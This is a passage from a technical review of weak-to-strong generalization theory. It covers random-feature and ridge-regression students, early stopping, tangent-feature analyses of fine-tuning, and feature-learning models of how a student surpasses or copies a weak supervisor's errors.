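The supervisor with an error of 0.1 shows where the gain comes from. Let g be the truth, scaled so that its square averages 1. A supervisor that fits g as well as its limited neurons allow shrinks its output. That output is 0.9g plus noise that is uncorrelated with g and whose square averages 0.09. The shrinkage and the noise together give the error of 0.1, since 0.1² + 0.09 = 0.1.

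Most of this noise has a higher degree than the true function, because each random neuron mixes many degrees and the supervisor has too few neurons to cancel all the unwanted high-degree parts.

1. The head starts at zero, so the student's error is 1.
2. The student picks up the low-degree part of the weak labels, which includes 0.9g. Its error drops below the supervisor's.
3. For a long time little happens, because a degree-4 part takes about d² = 10,000 times as long to learn as a degree-2 part.
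4. Eventually the student picks up the high-degree noise too, and its error climbs back to the supervisor's.

The table gives numerical values for this, with all the noise at degree 4 for simplicity. One unit of time is how long the student takes to learn 63% of a degree-2 part.

| Training time | Share of 0.9g learned | Share of noise learned | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 0.01% | 0.19 |
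| 7 | 99.9% | 0.07% | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 100% | 63% | 0.05 |
| 70,000 | 100% | 99.9% | 0.10 |

At its best the student outputs 0.9g, so its error is 0.1² = 0.01, which is the square of the supervisor's error. The student's features can express the noise, so only the stopping time keeps it out. In the projection example, by contrast, the student improved because it had no feature for ψ.

The stopping window in this example is wide, as any time between 7 and 1,000 gives an error of about 0.01. The window's edges are not always this clear. For a degree-2 truth and a supervisor with d⁵ neurons, Oliveira and Paquette find that stopping on the degree-2 timescale squares the supervisor's error, stopping on the degree-4 timescale raises it to the power 5/3, and stopping on the degree-6 timescale only reproduces the supervisor. With d = 100, a supervisor error of 10⁻⁶ would become 10⁻¹², 10⁻¹⁰ and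 10⁻⁶ respectively.

The right stopping time depends on the degree of the truth, so choosing it requires either knowing roughly how complicated the truth is or having some correct answers to check the student against. In the situation that weak-to-strong experiments are meant to imitate, neither may be available. The stopping time is therefore a third source of information, besides the features and the weak labels, and the theorems assume it is given.

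### Limits on the gain

Medvedev and colleagues also proved that the student's error is at least three quarters of the square of the supervisor's error. This limit applies to pretrained features as well as random ones, as long as the head starts at zero. It follows from a short geometric argument. Let h be the supervisor's output, s the student's output, and L the supervisor's error.

1. The supervisor does as well as its own features allow, so its error is uncorrelated with its output. The average of h² and the average of h·g are therefore both 1 − L.
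2. Training from zero multiplies each part of h by some number between 0 and 1. Every function one can reach this way lies inside a ball that has zero and h at opposite ends of a diameter. The ball's centre is h/2 and its radius is √(1 − L)/2.
3. The truth is at a distance of √(1 + 3L)/2 from the centre. The student's root-mean-square error is therefore at least (√(1 + 3L) − √(1 − L))/2.

Squaring this gives at least ¾L² for every L, and close to L² when L is small (0.0092 for L = 0.1). The argument doesn't depend on where the student's features came from, so even a perfectly pretrained student could not do better under these conditions. Oliveira and Paquette find a limit of exactly L² in their idealized formulas.

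A supervisor that is barely better than useless is also of little help. If L = 0.99, the student's error is at least 0.90. This is consistent with Wu and Sahai, whose student becomes almost always right when trained on nearly random labels, because they measured classification accuracy rather than squared error. A supervisor with L = 0.99 outputs 0.01g plus noise. A student that removed all the noise and kept 0.01g would have a squared error of 0.98 because its output is too small, but it would classify every input correctly because accuracy depends only on the output's sign.

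The student's gain is also limited by what the supervisor misses altogether. Oliveira and Paquette consider a truth that is nearly all degree 2, with a small degree-4 part that a supervisor with d³ neurons can't represent. Suppose d = 100 and the degree-4 part accounts for 1% of the truth. The supervisor's error then has two pieces of around 0.01 each, one from noise around the degree-2 part and one from the missing degree-4 part. Early stopping removes only the first, so at best the error falls from about 0.02 to about 0.01. The gain stays a constant factor however large d gets because, as they put it, the student "cannot recover what the teacher could not represent". An infinitely wide student can express the degree-4 part, but the labels contain hardly any of it.

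Even when the supervisor can represent everything, one stopping time may not suit every part of the truth. In another example, the degree-4 part is tiny, but the supervisor can represent it. By the time the student has learned this part, it has also begun to copy degree-4 noise, and the exponent of the gain drops from 2 to 5/3.

### Filters other than early stopping

Like early stopping, a *ridge penalty* can keep a supervisor's noise out of a head. It adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the training loss, which discourages large weights. In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) worked out how this penalty affects the *scaling law*, the rate at which error falls as the number of correct labels given to the supervisor grows.

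Their supervisor trains on n correct labels with random noise added. If its penalty is much too small, it fits the noise, and its error may not fall as n grows. A student trained on the supervisor's labels with a suitable penalty can still achieve the *minimax* rate, which is the fastest decrease in error that any method can guarantee from n noisy labels. In one case their formulas cover, the variance of the kth feature falls as 1/k² and its coefficient in the truth falls as 1/k^1.5, which gives a minimax rate of n^(−2/3). Increasing n from a thousand to a million would then cut the student's error by a factor of 100, while the supervisor's error would stay the same.

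The student never beats the rate that a well-tuned supervisor would have reached on the same n correct labels, so no student improves on the scaling law of a supervisor that is already well tuned. The student's penalty only extracts information from the noise that was already in the supervisor's labels. The student doesn't have to be the larger model in this setting. When weak labels are plentiful, Wu and colleagues find that an improved scaling law requires a student with fewer features than its supervisor, because having few features then keeps the noise out. A wider student can help when labels are limited and the supervisor's error comes mainly from having too few neurons.

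*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) uses neither early stopping nor a penalty. In its first model, supervisor and student have identical features and are trained to convergence with the same rule. The student can still outperform the supervisor if it has fewer weak labels than features. It then reproduces only part of the supervisor's solution, and on average it keeps more of the high-variance directions than of the low-variance ones. If the high-variance directions contain more signal relative to noise, the student improves on the supervisor. If every direction has the same variance, signal and noise shrink equally and there is no gain.

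In one simulation with 400 features, the supervisor learned from 200 noisy ground-truth labels. The student overtook it after training on about 17 of the supervisor's labels. In theory, this advantage ends at 400 labels, when the student becomes an exact copy of the supervisor. The student had no advantage in size, features or training, so its gain can hardly have come from knowledge the supervisor lacked.

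In Zeinalpour and Najafi's second model, the student has more random features than the supervisor, and it needs them. But it still copies the supervisor exactly if the weak labels and the student's features both outnumber the input dimensions. They show that a shortage of either labels or features can prevent this.

### What remains of the selection view

A supporter of the selection view can accept all of these theorems, because the student with random features also ends up at a point in a span that was fixed before the labels arrived. But the theorems show that we can't conclude that pretraining had put the answer in the frozen features just because a student using them beat its supervisor. In random-feature networks, the student beats its supervisor even though pretraining did not put the answer there.

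The natural fix is to replace "expressible" with "readable from few labels". Wide random features express every degree-2 function of 100 coordinates, but all 5,049 independent ones are equally prominent, so the features don't indicate which combination of them is correct. Without other information, the head needs thousands of labels to find that combination, and by any ordinary standard it has learned the answer from them. With the DINO features, by contrast, a head could separate a thousand categories from about 40 labels each, many of them wrong. It is reasonable to call that elicitation because it took so few labels, not because the features were frozen.

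This repair seems right, but the random-feature theorems aren't evidence for or against it. Medvedev et al. and Oliveira and Paquette both assume the student has unlimited weak labels, so their results can't show how many it needs. Testing the repair would require varying the number of labels and comparing the pretrained network with an untrained one.

Another reply is that the gain PGR counts is *denoising*, which is neither elicitation nor learning. If someone measures a table fifty times with a shaky hand, the average is more accurate than nearly all of the measurements, but nobody would say that averaging elicited knowledge of the table or taught anyone a new fact about it. On this view, the random-feature student learned from the labels which function to compute as its error fell from 1 to 0.1. The fall from 0.1 to 0.01, which is the only part PGR counts, was denoising.

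The student now gives good answers where its supervisor gave bad ones, which is new and useful to anyone relying on it. But a statistician with the same weak labels and the same preference for simple functions could have smoothed out the noise without a strong model, so the gain isn't evidence about a strong model's knowledge. This argument applies to frozen networks only when the supervisor's errors are mostly noise around a correct signal. Alignment researchers are at least as worried about supervisors who lack a concept altogether.

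Pretraining could make a difference there. In the earlier example, 1% of the truth g is a degree-4 part that the supervisor can't represent, and the supervisor's error is about 0.02. The student with random features gets stuck at about 0.01 because it learns the two degrees separately. If pretraining had instead given the student one dominant feature equal to g, the weak labels would be strongly correlated with that feature, and early in training the head would give it a weight of about 0.98. The student would then output 0.98g, which includes nearly all of the degree-4 part that its supervisor never produced, and its error would be about 0.0004. The term "elicitation" fits this case exactly, because the labels were needed only to select a feature the network already contained. The AlexNet experiment doesn't show how much of the student's 7.6-point lead came from elicitation of this kind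 and how much came from denoising.

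## The case that results from frozen networks carry over to full fine-tuning

Results about heads matter for ordinary fine-tuning only if they still hold when training can change all the weights. The main theoretical reason to think they do is that fine-tuning may change each pretrained weight only slightly. If the changes are small enough, the whole network behaves like a head on fixed features, although these aren't the features of the last layer.

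### Fine-tuning as a head on gradients

Write θ0 for the pretrained weights, Δ for the change that fine-tuning makes to them, and f(x; θ) for the network's output on input x. The first-order, or straight-line, approximation is

f(x; θ0 + Δ) ≈ f(x; θ0) + ∇f(x; θ0)·Δ

The *gradient* ∇f(x; θ0) is a list with one number per weight, giving how fast the output on x changes with that weight. It depends on x and the pretrained weights, but not on Δ. The right-hand side therefore has nearly the same form as w·φ(x) + b, with the gradient in place of φ(x), Δ in place of w, and the pretrained output in place of b, although the pretrained output varies with x and b does not. The entries of the gradient are the *tangent features*, and fine-tuning is in the tangent-feature regime as long as the approximation holds.

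For example, suppose the network f(x) = v·u·x has two weights, which pretraining has set to u = 2 and v = 3. Its output is 6x, and its tangent features are 3x (for u) and 2x (for v). If fine-tuning raises both weights by 0.1, the approximation gives 6x + 0.3x + 0.2x = 6.5x, and the true output is 2.1 × 3.1 × x = 6.51x. If fine-tuning raises both weights by 1, the approximation gives 11x and the true output is 12x. The approximation leaves out the product of the two changes, so making each change ten times as large makes the error a hundred times as large. The last-layer feature, ux, changes in both cases, which the tangent-feature regime allows only if the change is small.

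In this regime, a training step on one example x′ changes the prediction for x in proportion to ∇f(x; θ0)·∇f(x′; θ0). The table of these products for all pairs of examples is the *tangent kernel*. Researchers can compute it from the pretrained network and use kernel regression to predict the result of fine-tuning without running it. *Helpful or Harmful Data* (2024), for example, uses this method as a substitute for fine-tuning that takes less compute when estimating how much each training example contributes to a language model's predictions.

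Weak-to-strong theorists use the same approximation to justify working with frozen features. Wu and Sahai cite it as their reason for studying linear models of fine-tuning. In *Discrepancies are Virtue*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) also analyze weak-to-strong training as a regression problem, but they start from the observation that fine-tuning often takes place in a space with few effective dimensions.

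Some theorems on heads, such as Charikar and colleagues' misfit theorem, carry over directly. The misfit theorem does not depend on φ coming from the last layer. It requires a convex set of functions that contains the true function, and the functions reachable by varying Δ form a convex set. Medvedev and colleagues' limit on the gain does not carry over directly, because it assumes that the student's output starts at zero, while a fine-tuned network's output starts at f(x; θ0). If the pretrained output is already correct, a student that stops training immediately has no error, however bad its supervisor is.

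### Far more features than labels

One objection is that the tangent feature vector is much larger than the last layer's feature vector. RoBERTa-base, a small language model that researchers often use for this kind of work, has 768 features in its last layer and about 125 million tangent features, one for each weight. If the network ends in a linear head, the gradient with respect to the head's weights is φ(x), so the tangent features include all the last-layer features and a great many others.

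Full fine-tuning removes some of the restrictions that made frozen networks informative. If two reviews have identical last-layer features but different activations in lower layers, a head cannot separate them. Fine-tuning usually can, even while the first-order approximation holds, because the reviews' tangent features will usually differ.

It also weakens the misfit theorem. With many more tangent features than labels, the student can typically fit every weak label, including the wrong ones, if training runs long enough. A student with 125 million features may well have one for ψ, the supervisor's mistake in the earlier projection example, and so copy the mistake. Theorems like Wu and Sahai's, in which the gain depends on how prominent the right direction is, are weakened less because they already allow for a student that can express everything. Dong and colleagues assume a low effective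 dimension, which may also help, since most of the 125 million features might then hardly matter. But the directions that do matter need not be the prominent ones in the last layer.

If fine-tuning stays in the tangent-feature regime, the mathematics of fixed features applies to it. But a score or misfit measured with a last-layer head doesn't necessarily carry over, because that head used different features.

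### Evidence from language models

*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, by Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), is the standard reference for the claim that language models stay in this regime. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on 14 classification tasks, using 16 or 64 correctly labelled examples per class. For most experiments, they turned each task into filling in a blank, so the model didn't need a new head. To classify a film review, for instance, they appended "It was ___." and compared the model's scores for "great" and "terrible".

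They checked the regime in three ways, with thresholds they chose by hand:

- Kernel regression should reach at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance.
- The first-order formula, with the actual Δ from fine-tuning plugged in, should recover at least half of the improvement that fine-tuning made.
- The tangent kernel should change by a relative distance of less than 2.0 during fine-tuning.

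Kernel regression passed the first check on 12 of the 14 tasks, and on 8 of those fine-tuning also consistently passed the other two checks. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, fine-tuning with 64 examples per class got 89.7% right and kernel regression got 89.2%. On TREC, where the task is to identify the type of answer a question calls for, fine-tuning got 93.2% and kernel regression 77.8%. Malladi and colleagues suspect that the gap on TREC comes from the prompt, which was little more than a colon and so gave the model hardly any indication of the task.

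The thresholds are generous, since a model can pass the second check even if the first-order formula misses nearly half of what fine-tuning achieved. The checks can also disagree. With 64 examples per class on MNLI and SNLI, which test whether one sentence follows from another, the kernel passed the third check in all five random samples of training data, but the first-order formula failed in all five. A nearly constant kernel alone therefore does not show that fine-tuning is linear.

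The theory in the paper explains why the prompt matters. Malladi and colleagues prove that fine-tuning a sufficiently wide pretrained network stays in the tangent-feature regime if, as width grows, the network's answers on the prompted task approach perfection before any fine-tuning. The loss on each example is then almost flat, so training moves the weights very little. This fits the elicitation reading but gives it only limited support, because the theorem covers tasks that the model could nearly do already, where few people would have said that fine-tuning taught it much.

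The theorem also requires the pretrained network's prediction to match the training label on every example. In weak-to-strong training, even a perfectly accurate network fails this condition, because some of the weak labels are wrong. The regime may still hold in practice if the labels are mostly right or training is short, but this proof doesn't establish that.

### When fine-tuning leaves the regime

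A more recent paper makes the conditions easier to see. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, prove that with squared error the weights move a distance of at most

2 × S × E × t

where S is the steepest rate at which the outputs change with the weights near θ0, E is the distance between the pretrained outputs and the training labels, and t is the training time, roughly the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Long training and high learning rates both increase t. A task far from pretraining increases E, and so do wrong labels on examples that the model would have answered correctly. Since this is an upper bound, a large value doesn't prove that the weights move far. It only removes the guarantee that they don't.

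Malladi and colleagues ran into problems under several of these conditions. When they added a new classification head in place of the fill-in-the-blank prompt, kernel regression fell behind fine-tuning by up to 16 percentage points on tasks where the gap with a prompt was only 3, even though they had first trained the head on the frozen network to give it a good starting point. On AG News, a set of news articles to sort by topic, kernel regression did well, but fine-tuning with the Adam optimizer still left the regime. They attribute this to the learning rate, since a very small one could solve the task but the most accurate run used a larger one. Developers who choose the learning rate that gives the best accuracy may therefore leave the regime. Malladi and colleagues also doubt that their results describe longer training, since their analysis of Adam covers only the early stage of training.

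Rahimi Afzal and colleagues propose deliberately keeping fine-tuning in the regime by penalizing the squared distance from the pretrained weights. This stops the bound on movement from growing without limit as training continues. They tested the penalty on RoBERTa-base with LoRA, a method that trains small low-rank updates to the weight matrices. These are some of their results on SST-2. The third column gives the distance between the outputs of the fine-tuned network and those of its linear approximation.

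| Strength of penalty | Distance the weights moved | Distance from linear approximation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 3.33 | 93.0% |
| 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |

With a penalty of 10, the weights moved less than a seventh as far as they did without one, and accuracy was about the same. The larger movement was evidently unnecessary for this task, which supports modeling fine-tuning as a small change. But the distance from the linear approximation (third column) fell by only about 18%, and weak penalties made it larger than no penalty did. Staying near the pretrained weights is therefore related to behaving linearly, but is a poor measure of it.

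Both papers used a small model and correct labels. Their results make it plausible that short fine-tuning on a familiar, well-prompted task is close to linear, but they don't support the broader claim that fine-tuning large language models is mostly like this.

### Which weak errors the student copies

In *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025) give that broader statement, citing Malladi and colleagues, as one reason for analyzing heads on fixed features. Their stronger argument is experimental. They derive a prediction from frozen features and then test it on models they fully fine-tuned.

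In Xue and colleagues' theory, the supervisor is a head on one set of fixed features and the student is a head on another. Both minimize squared error plus a ridge penalty, and the ceiling model trains on the same inputs as the student. Xue and colleagues study the *prediction gap*, the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the ceiling model's. If the ceiling model is almost perfect, the prediction gap almost equals the student's error.

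The analysis splits each model's features into two parts. The *principal representation* consists of directions along which the training sample closely resembles the whole population in how much the inputs vary and how that variation relates to the labels. The remaining directions must be either negligible or so numerous and weak that different examples have almost nothing in common along them. These directions allow benign overfitting and otherwise act mainly like an extra ridge penalty.

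Suppose there are n weakly labelled inputs, and let K be the n-by-n table of inner products between their principal representations. Define

P = (K/n) × (K/n + cI)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix and c combines the ridge penalty with the effect of the leftover directions. Applied to a list of n labels, P keeps the patterns that the model can easily produce and shrinks the others. If a pattern has strength μ in the features (an eigenvalue of K/n), P multiplies it by μ/(μ + c). With c = 0.1, it keeps 91% of a pattern with μ = 1 and 9% of a pattern with μ = 0.01.

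Write P_w for the supervisor's version, P_s for the student's, and y for the list of correct labels. The main result then follows, roughly, in four steps:

1. The supervisor's outputs are about P_w y, so the part of the truth it misses is (I − P_w)y.
2. The student trains on P_w y and ends up with about P_s P_w y.
3. The ceiling trains on y and ends up with about P_s y.
4. The difference is P_s(I − P_w)y, and the average of its squared entries is the prediction gap.

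Xue and colleagues prove this up to an error term that vanishes as the number of samples grows. The operator P_s(I − P_w) picks out what the student could have learned but the supervisor cannot. If a weak error lies within the student's principal representation, the student cannot distinguish it from the signal, so it learns the error and repeats it on new inputs. If the error lies outside, the student may memorize it on the training set, but this hardly affects its predictions on new inputs.

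Here is their simplest example, with numbers. The truth y has an average square of 1. The supervisor's one useful feature mixes y with an unrelated noise ζ, which also has an average square of 1, and y accounts for 60% of the feature's variance. The supervisor's best estimate of y is 0.6y + 0.49ζ, so its average squared error is 0.4² + 0.49² = 0.4. The student's one useful feature is y itself. Both models also have a very large number of noise features.

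The student fits the weak labels almost perfectly during training, including ζ. On new inputs it outputs only 0.6y, because only y belongs to its principal representation. This removes the error from ζ but leaves out 0.4y, so the student's error is 0.4² = 0.16. The student had a feature for y, so the missing 0.4y is knowledge that the weak labels failed to elicit.

If the student has a second prominent feature, equal to ζ, its principal representation covers both parts of the supervisor's error. The student then copies both, and its error rises to 0.4. With correct labels, this student would have been just as good as the first one. This is a simple example of the earlier objection about tangent features. Full fine-tuning gives the student access to many more directions. If some of the prominent ones match the supervisor's mistakes, a student that improves on its supervisor with a frozen network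 might only imitate it when fine-tuned.

The theory also assumes that the supervisor learned from correct labels and errs because its features are inadequate. Charikar and colleagues' theorem allows any errors. A human rater who consistently rewards flattery, for instance, would fit that theorem's assumptions more easily than those of Xue and colleagues.

### A prediction without labels

The prediction gap depends on the labels y, which someone who needs weak supervision doesn't have. Xue and colleagues therefore bound the gap using the operator norm of P_s(I − P_w), the largest factor by which this matrix can stretch any list of labels. The gap is at most the square of this norm times the average squared label, plus an error that vanishes as the sample size grows. Computing the norm requires only unlabelled inputs and the features of both models.

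The bound from this metric can be loose. In the example with a single useful student feature, the bound is 0.4, no better than the supervisor's error, although the true gap is 0.16. A variant of the metric, based on P_s(I − P_w)P_s, gives exactly 0.16 there, but the two did about equally well in the experiments. Neither uses labels, so each gives the same value for every task on the same inputs. They can help in choosing among supervisors for a given student, but not in identifying the tasks on which weak supervision will work.

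Xue and colleagues tested the metric in three experiments covering eight datasets. The first used 150 small transformers as supervisors, and the other two used 52 language models, including the two students. In each experiment they kept the student fixed, varied the supervisor, and measured the rank correlation between the metric and the student's error. This correlation is 1 if the two put the supervisors in the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated.

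| Task | Student | Supervisors | What they trained | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three datasets of molecular properties | MolBERT | 150 small transformers | Head only | High |
| Two language datasets | NV-Embed-v2 | 22 embedding models | Head only | High |
| Science questions, product reviews and reading comprehension | Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | Whole model | High; about 0.6 with the worst settings |

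The molecular supervisors each had two layers but differed in width and in length of pretraining, which ranged from 1 to 50 passes through the data. Some of the narrowest supervised better than wider ones, probably because they were pretrained longer. The metric reflected this, but model size did not. In the language experiment with full fine-tuning, size was also a poor guide to which of the smaller models supervised better.

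The first two experiments show that the theory works for heads on real features, even when the task is classification and the loss is cross-entropy. Only the third is evidence on whether the results carry over to full fine-tuning. It followed Burns and colleagues in replacing the model's output layer with a new linear head and training all the weights for one pass through the data. A single pass at a low learning rate should help keep the weights near their starting point. But Malladi and colleagues found that a new head made the tangent approximation worse, so their work doesn't justify relying on the approximation in the third experiment.

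The correlation holds up fairly well, with some qualifications. The metric has four adjustable settings, and in this experiment Xue and colleagues tried 98 combinations for each dataset and reported the best. Even the worst combinations gave a correlation of about 0.6 on all three datasets, so the result does not depend entirely on that selection. Some correlation would also appear simply because a supervisor whose features cover more of the task tends to be more accurate, and more accurate labels generally produce a better student.

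For the fully fine-tuned student, Xue and colleagues computed the metric from activations throughout the pretrained network, because last-layer features, the ones a last-layer head would use, gave worse results. They suggest that the cause is the complicated way layers interact during fine-tuning. The result is also what one would expect if full fine-tuning draws on information that such a head cannot reach. They mention tangent features as a more principled option for later work, but didn't use them. Still, features measured before any fine-tuning can predict which supervisors will produce better fine-tuned students, so pretraining still shapes the outcome when all the weights can change.

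## The case that training the features is a different process

In the tangent-feature regime, fine-tuning can only reweight features that the pretrained network already computes. Outside that regime, training can also create new features or destroy existing ones. Three theoretical papers study this process in small networks trained on weak labels. They differ mainly in what the student starts with. Oh and colleagues start it from random weights. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give it one of the two features that the task needs. Awano and Suzuki give it a small region that contains the right feature, but not the feature's position within that region.

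### Easy and hard signals

Oh and colleagues model an image as three patches in random order. One patch is pure noise, and the other two carry signals about the label, which is +1 or −1. If the task is to recognize dogs, an *easy* signal might be the face, and a *hard* signal might be the tail, which takes up less of the image or appears in fewer images. Some images carry two easy signals, some carry two hard signals, and some carry one of each.

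Each label has its own easy vector and hard vector, and all four vectors are at right angles to each other. The easy vector is always the same, but the hard vector appears with a random sign. If ν is the hard vector for the label +1, a hard patch with that label is ν half the time and −ν the other half.

The weak supervisor is a *linear convolutional network*, which applies the same weights w to every patch and adds up the results. It can't use hard patches to predict the label, because their random sign means that a hard patch adds w·ν to the score as often as it subtracts it. Oh and colleagues prove that every such network misclassifies exactly half of the hard-only inputs. When trained on correct labels, the network does learn the easy signal, which is enough to classify all the other inputs, so its total error approaches half the share of hard-only inputs.

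The student is a two-layer network with ReLU neurons. Half of its neurons push the output toward +1 and half toward −1. Each takes the dot product of its weights with every patch and replaces negative results with zero. A pair of neurons, one with weights along ν and the other along −ν, will therefore respond to the hard signal whichever sign it has, and a student with such neurons can classify every input correctly. The student starts without these neurons because its weights are small random numbers. Training changes those weights and leaves the output layer fixed, which is the reverse of training a head on a frozen network.

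### How correct labels for one signal teach another

In Oh and colleagues' simulation, 40% of inputs were easy-only, 30% were hard-only and 30% had both signals. The supervisor scored 85.1% on the test set, about as well as a linear network can do here. For every 100 inputs it labels, the hard patches divide roughly as follows.

| Kind of input | Hard patches | With a correct weak label | With a wrong weak label |
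|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Hard-only | 60 | 30 | 30 |

At the start of training, every example has equal influence on the student's weights. The hard-only inputs push the weights in both directions and cancel out, which leaves the 30 patches from inputs with both signals. The supervisor labelled these inputs correctly because of the face, but they also contained the tail. Neurons that start slightly on the ν side grow towards ν, and those on the other side grow towards −ν. The student learns to recognize tails on their own, which its supervisor could only guess at.

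This student had no pretraining, so it had no knowledge to elicit. It started with only a suitable architecture and learned the hard signal from the weak labels. The result also shows that a supervisor can teach a concept it lacks if the concept regularly appears alongside something the supervisor gets right, which answers the objection that such teaching is impossible.

That condition explains why the random-feature student of Oliveira and Paquette could not recover the part of the truth its supervisor missed. In their model, the missing part is uncorrelated with everything the supervisor represents, whereas in the model of Oh and colleagues, faces and tails occur together. This difference does not depend on whether the features change, because a head on frozen features would learn from the same overlap if those features already included detectors for ν and −ν. Feature learning constructs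 those detectors when they are missing.

Oh and colleagues did not test a head on the student's random starting neurons, but *Classifying high-dimensional Gaussian mixtures* (2021) makes that comparison on a related problem with four clusters of inputs. Two-layer networks solve the problem when their features are trained, while heads on random features fail. Training the features from random starting weights is not always enough, though. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), Yao, Wang and colleagues describe a class of harder concepts for which a student needs to start from pretrained weights.

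### Too little data, enough data and too much training

How well the student learns the hard signal depends on how many weak labels it gets. With few labels, it can fit each one by memorizing that input's noise patch, which never recurs. Oh and colleagues call this the *data-scarce* regime and show that the outcome there depends on

Q = n × b² × ‖ν‖⁴ / (σ⁴ × d)

where n is the number of weak labels, b is the share of inputs with both signals, ‖ν‖ is the length of the hard vector, σ is the size of the noise in each coordinate and d is the number of coordinates in a patch. If Q is above some constant, the student fits all the weak labels, including the wrong ones, and its error on new hard-only inputs is still small and shrinks exponentially as Q grows. This is benign overfitting again. If Q is below a second constant, the student's total error is at least 12% of the share of hard-only inputs,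 however long it trains.

The theorem doesn't give the constants, but the simulation has one case on each side. With 75 weak labels, Q was about 0.5, and the student's test accuracy stayed close to its supervisor's. With 2,000 labels, Q was about 13.5, and the student did better than its supervisor. These runs illustrate the theorem but don't strictly test it, because it assumes that inputs with both signals are much more common than hard-only ones, and here they were equally common.

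In the *data-abundant* regime, the signals recur so often that the student learns them before it memorizes much noise. Oh and colleagues prove that, at some early point in training, the student predicts the true label of every training input, so its predictions differ from the supervisor's labels exactly where those labels are wrong. With 20,000 weak labels, the simulated student came close to perfect test accuracy while matching only about 85% of its training labels, but its test accuracy fell as training continued. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, accuracy often levels off near or below the supervisor's after such a decline.

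They suggest a cause for this decline, though they don't prove that it must happen. A small calculation can illustrate the cause. With the loss they use, a label pulls on the network with force 1/(1 + e^z), where z is the network's current score in favour of that label. At the start z is 0, so every force is 0.5. For every 100 inputs, the pull towards the hard signal is then 60 × 0.5 = 30 and the pull away from it is 30 × 0.5 = 15.

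Suppose the student has since reached a score of 3 for the true label on inputs with both signals, and a score of 1 on hard-only inputs. Each input with both signals now pulls with a force of 0.05, because the student already fits it well. Each correctly labelled hard-only input pulls with 0.27, and each wrongly labelled one with 0.73. The total pull towards the hard signal is 30 × 0.05 + 30 × 0.27, or about 10, and the total pull away from it is 30 × 0.73, or about 22. Further training therefore weakens the detectors that earlier training built, because the inputs that taught the hard signal now contribute little and the hard-only inputs are labelled correctly only half the time.

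This doesn't happen in the data-scarce regime because the student can fit the wrong labels using noise, which keeps the forces more even. It also differs from the process in random-feature networks, where long training adds the supervisor's noise to the head but leaves the features intact.

Oh and colleagues also used a modified version of the MNIST handwritten digits. They dimmed the digits 4 to 9 to 2% of their brightness to make them hard signals, surrounded every digit with noise, and joined the digits in pairs that were either both odd or both even. The task was to tell odd pairs from even ones. The supervisor was a small network trained on 500 correct labels, and the student was a convolutional network. The results are averages over five runs.

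| Weak labels | Supervisor | Student | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.1% | 84.6% | −1.4 |
| 1,000 | 85.9% | 88.3% | +2.4 |
| 1,500 | 86.4% | 88.5% | +2.0 |
| 2,000 | 86.7% | 87.4% | +0.8 |
| 2,500 | 85.9% | 86.6% | +0.7 |

The gain rises and then falls, as the theory suggests, but the evidence is weak. The standard deviation of the student's accuracy between runs was 1.2 to 4 points, as large as most of the gains.

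Even a clear rise and fall would not show that features had changed, because Zeinalpour and Najafi get the same pattern from linear models with fixed features. They also cite a large study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues (2025), in which adding more supervisor-labelled examples eventually drove the student's gain towards zero, even when the student had much more capacity than its supervisor. Identifying the mechanism would require examining the features themselves.

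### One gradient step from a pretrained start

Moniri and Hassani begin with a student that already has the hard feature. Their example is holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language. This takes reasoning, which is hard to acquire but useful for many tasks, and vocabulary and grammar, which are easy to acquire but specific to the language. They model the correct label as

y = σ_e(β_e·x) + σ_h(β_h·x)

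where β_e and β_h are two directions at right angles in the input space. The function σ_e has an overall upward or downward trend, which makes β_e easy to find. The function σ_h has no such trend, so β_h leaves no trace in the first training step.

1. The supervisor starts from random weights and takes one gradient step on correct labels. Its neurons are now partly aligned with β_e, but their alignment with β_h is close to zero when the input has many dimensions.
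2. The student starts from random weights plus a component along β_h, which stands for what pretraining gave it.
3. The student takes one gradient step on the supervisor's labels. Its neurons are now aligned with both directions.

The student did not have β_e before training and learned it from the supervisor. The weak labels neither elicited nor taught β_h, which the student already had and kept through the training step. Moniri and Hassani warn that training for too long on the supervisor's labels can make the student forget β_h. Training only a head on a frozen network avoids this risk, because the head can ignore a feature but cannot erase it.

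The theorem covers only the alignment of the first-layer weights, not the student's error. It shows that the student has more of the relevant features than its supervisor, but not that the student gives better answers. It also assumes the most interesting part, that the student begins with exactly the right hard direction.

### A known subspace and an unknown direction

Awano and Suzuki assume less. Their models are *reward models*, which score chat replies so that developers can train a language model to produce the better ones. A prompt and a reply together are a list x of d numbers, and the true reward is a sum over several tasks:

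r(x) = π₁σ₁(θ₁·x) + … + π_Kσ_K(θ_K·x)

Each task k has a weight π_k, a direction θ_k and a curve σ_k that turns the position along that direction into a score. For example, politeness could be one task and factual accuracy another. The student has a separate group of neurons for each task. For the target task, pretraining has narrowed the direction θ to a subspace V with s dimensions, where s is much smaller than d. The student's neurons for this task point in random directions within V.

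The difficulty depends on the *information exponent* p, the lowest power of t with which the curve is correlated when t is normally distributed. For example, t⁴ − 6t² + 3 has p = 4 because it is uncorrelated with t, t² and t³. A neuron's *alignment* is the cosine of the angle between its weights and θ. In ordinary training, a neuron with a small alignment z receives a signal proportional to z^(p−1). A random direction in 100 dimensions has an alignment of about 0.1 with θ, so if p = 4, z^(p−1) is only about 0.001.

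The supervisor is a small network that has learned the target task from correct labels, and all its neurons point almost exactly along θ. The student then trains as follows.

1. It draws an input x from its own distribution, which lies almost entirely within V. This represents a pretrained model that writes mostly relevant text when prompted about the target task.
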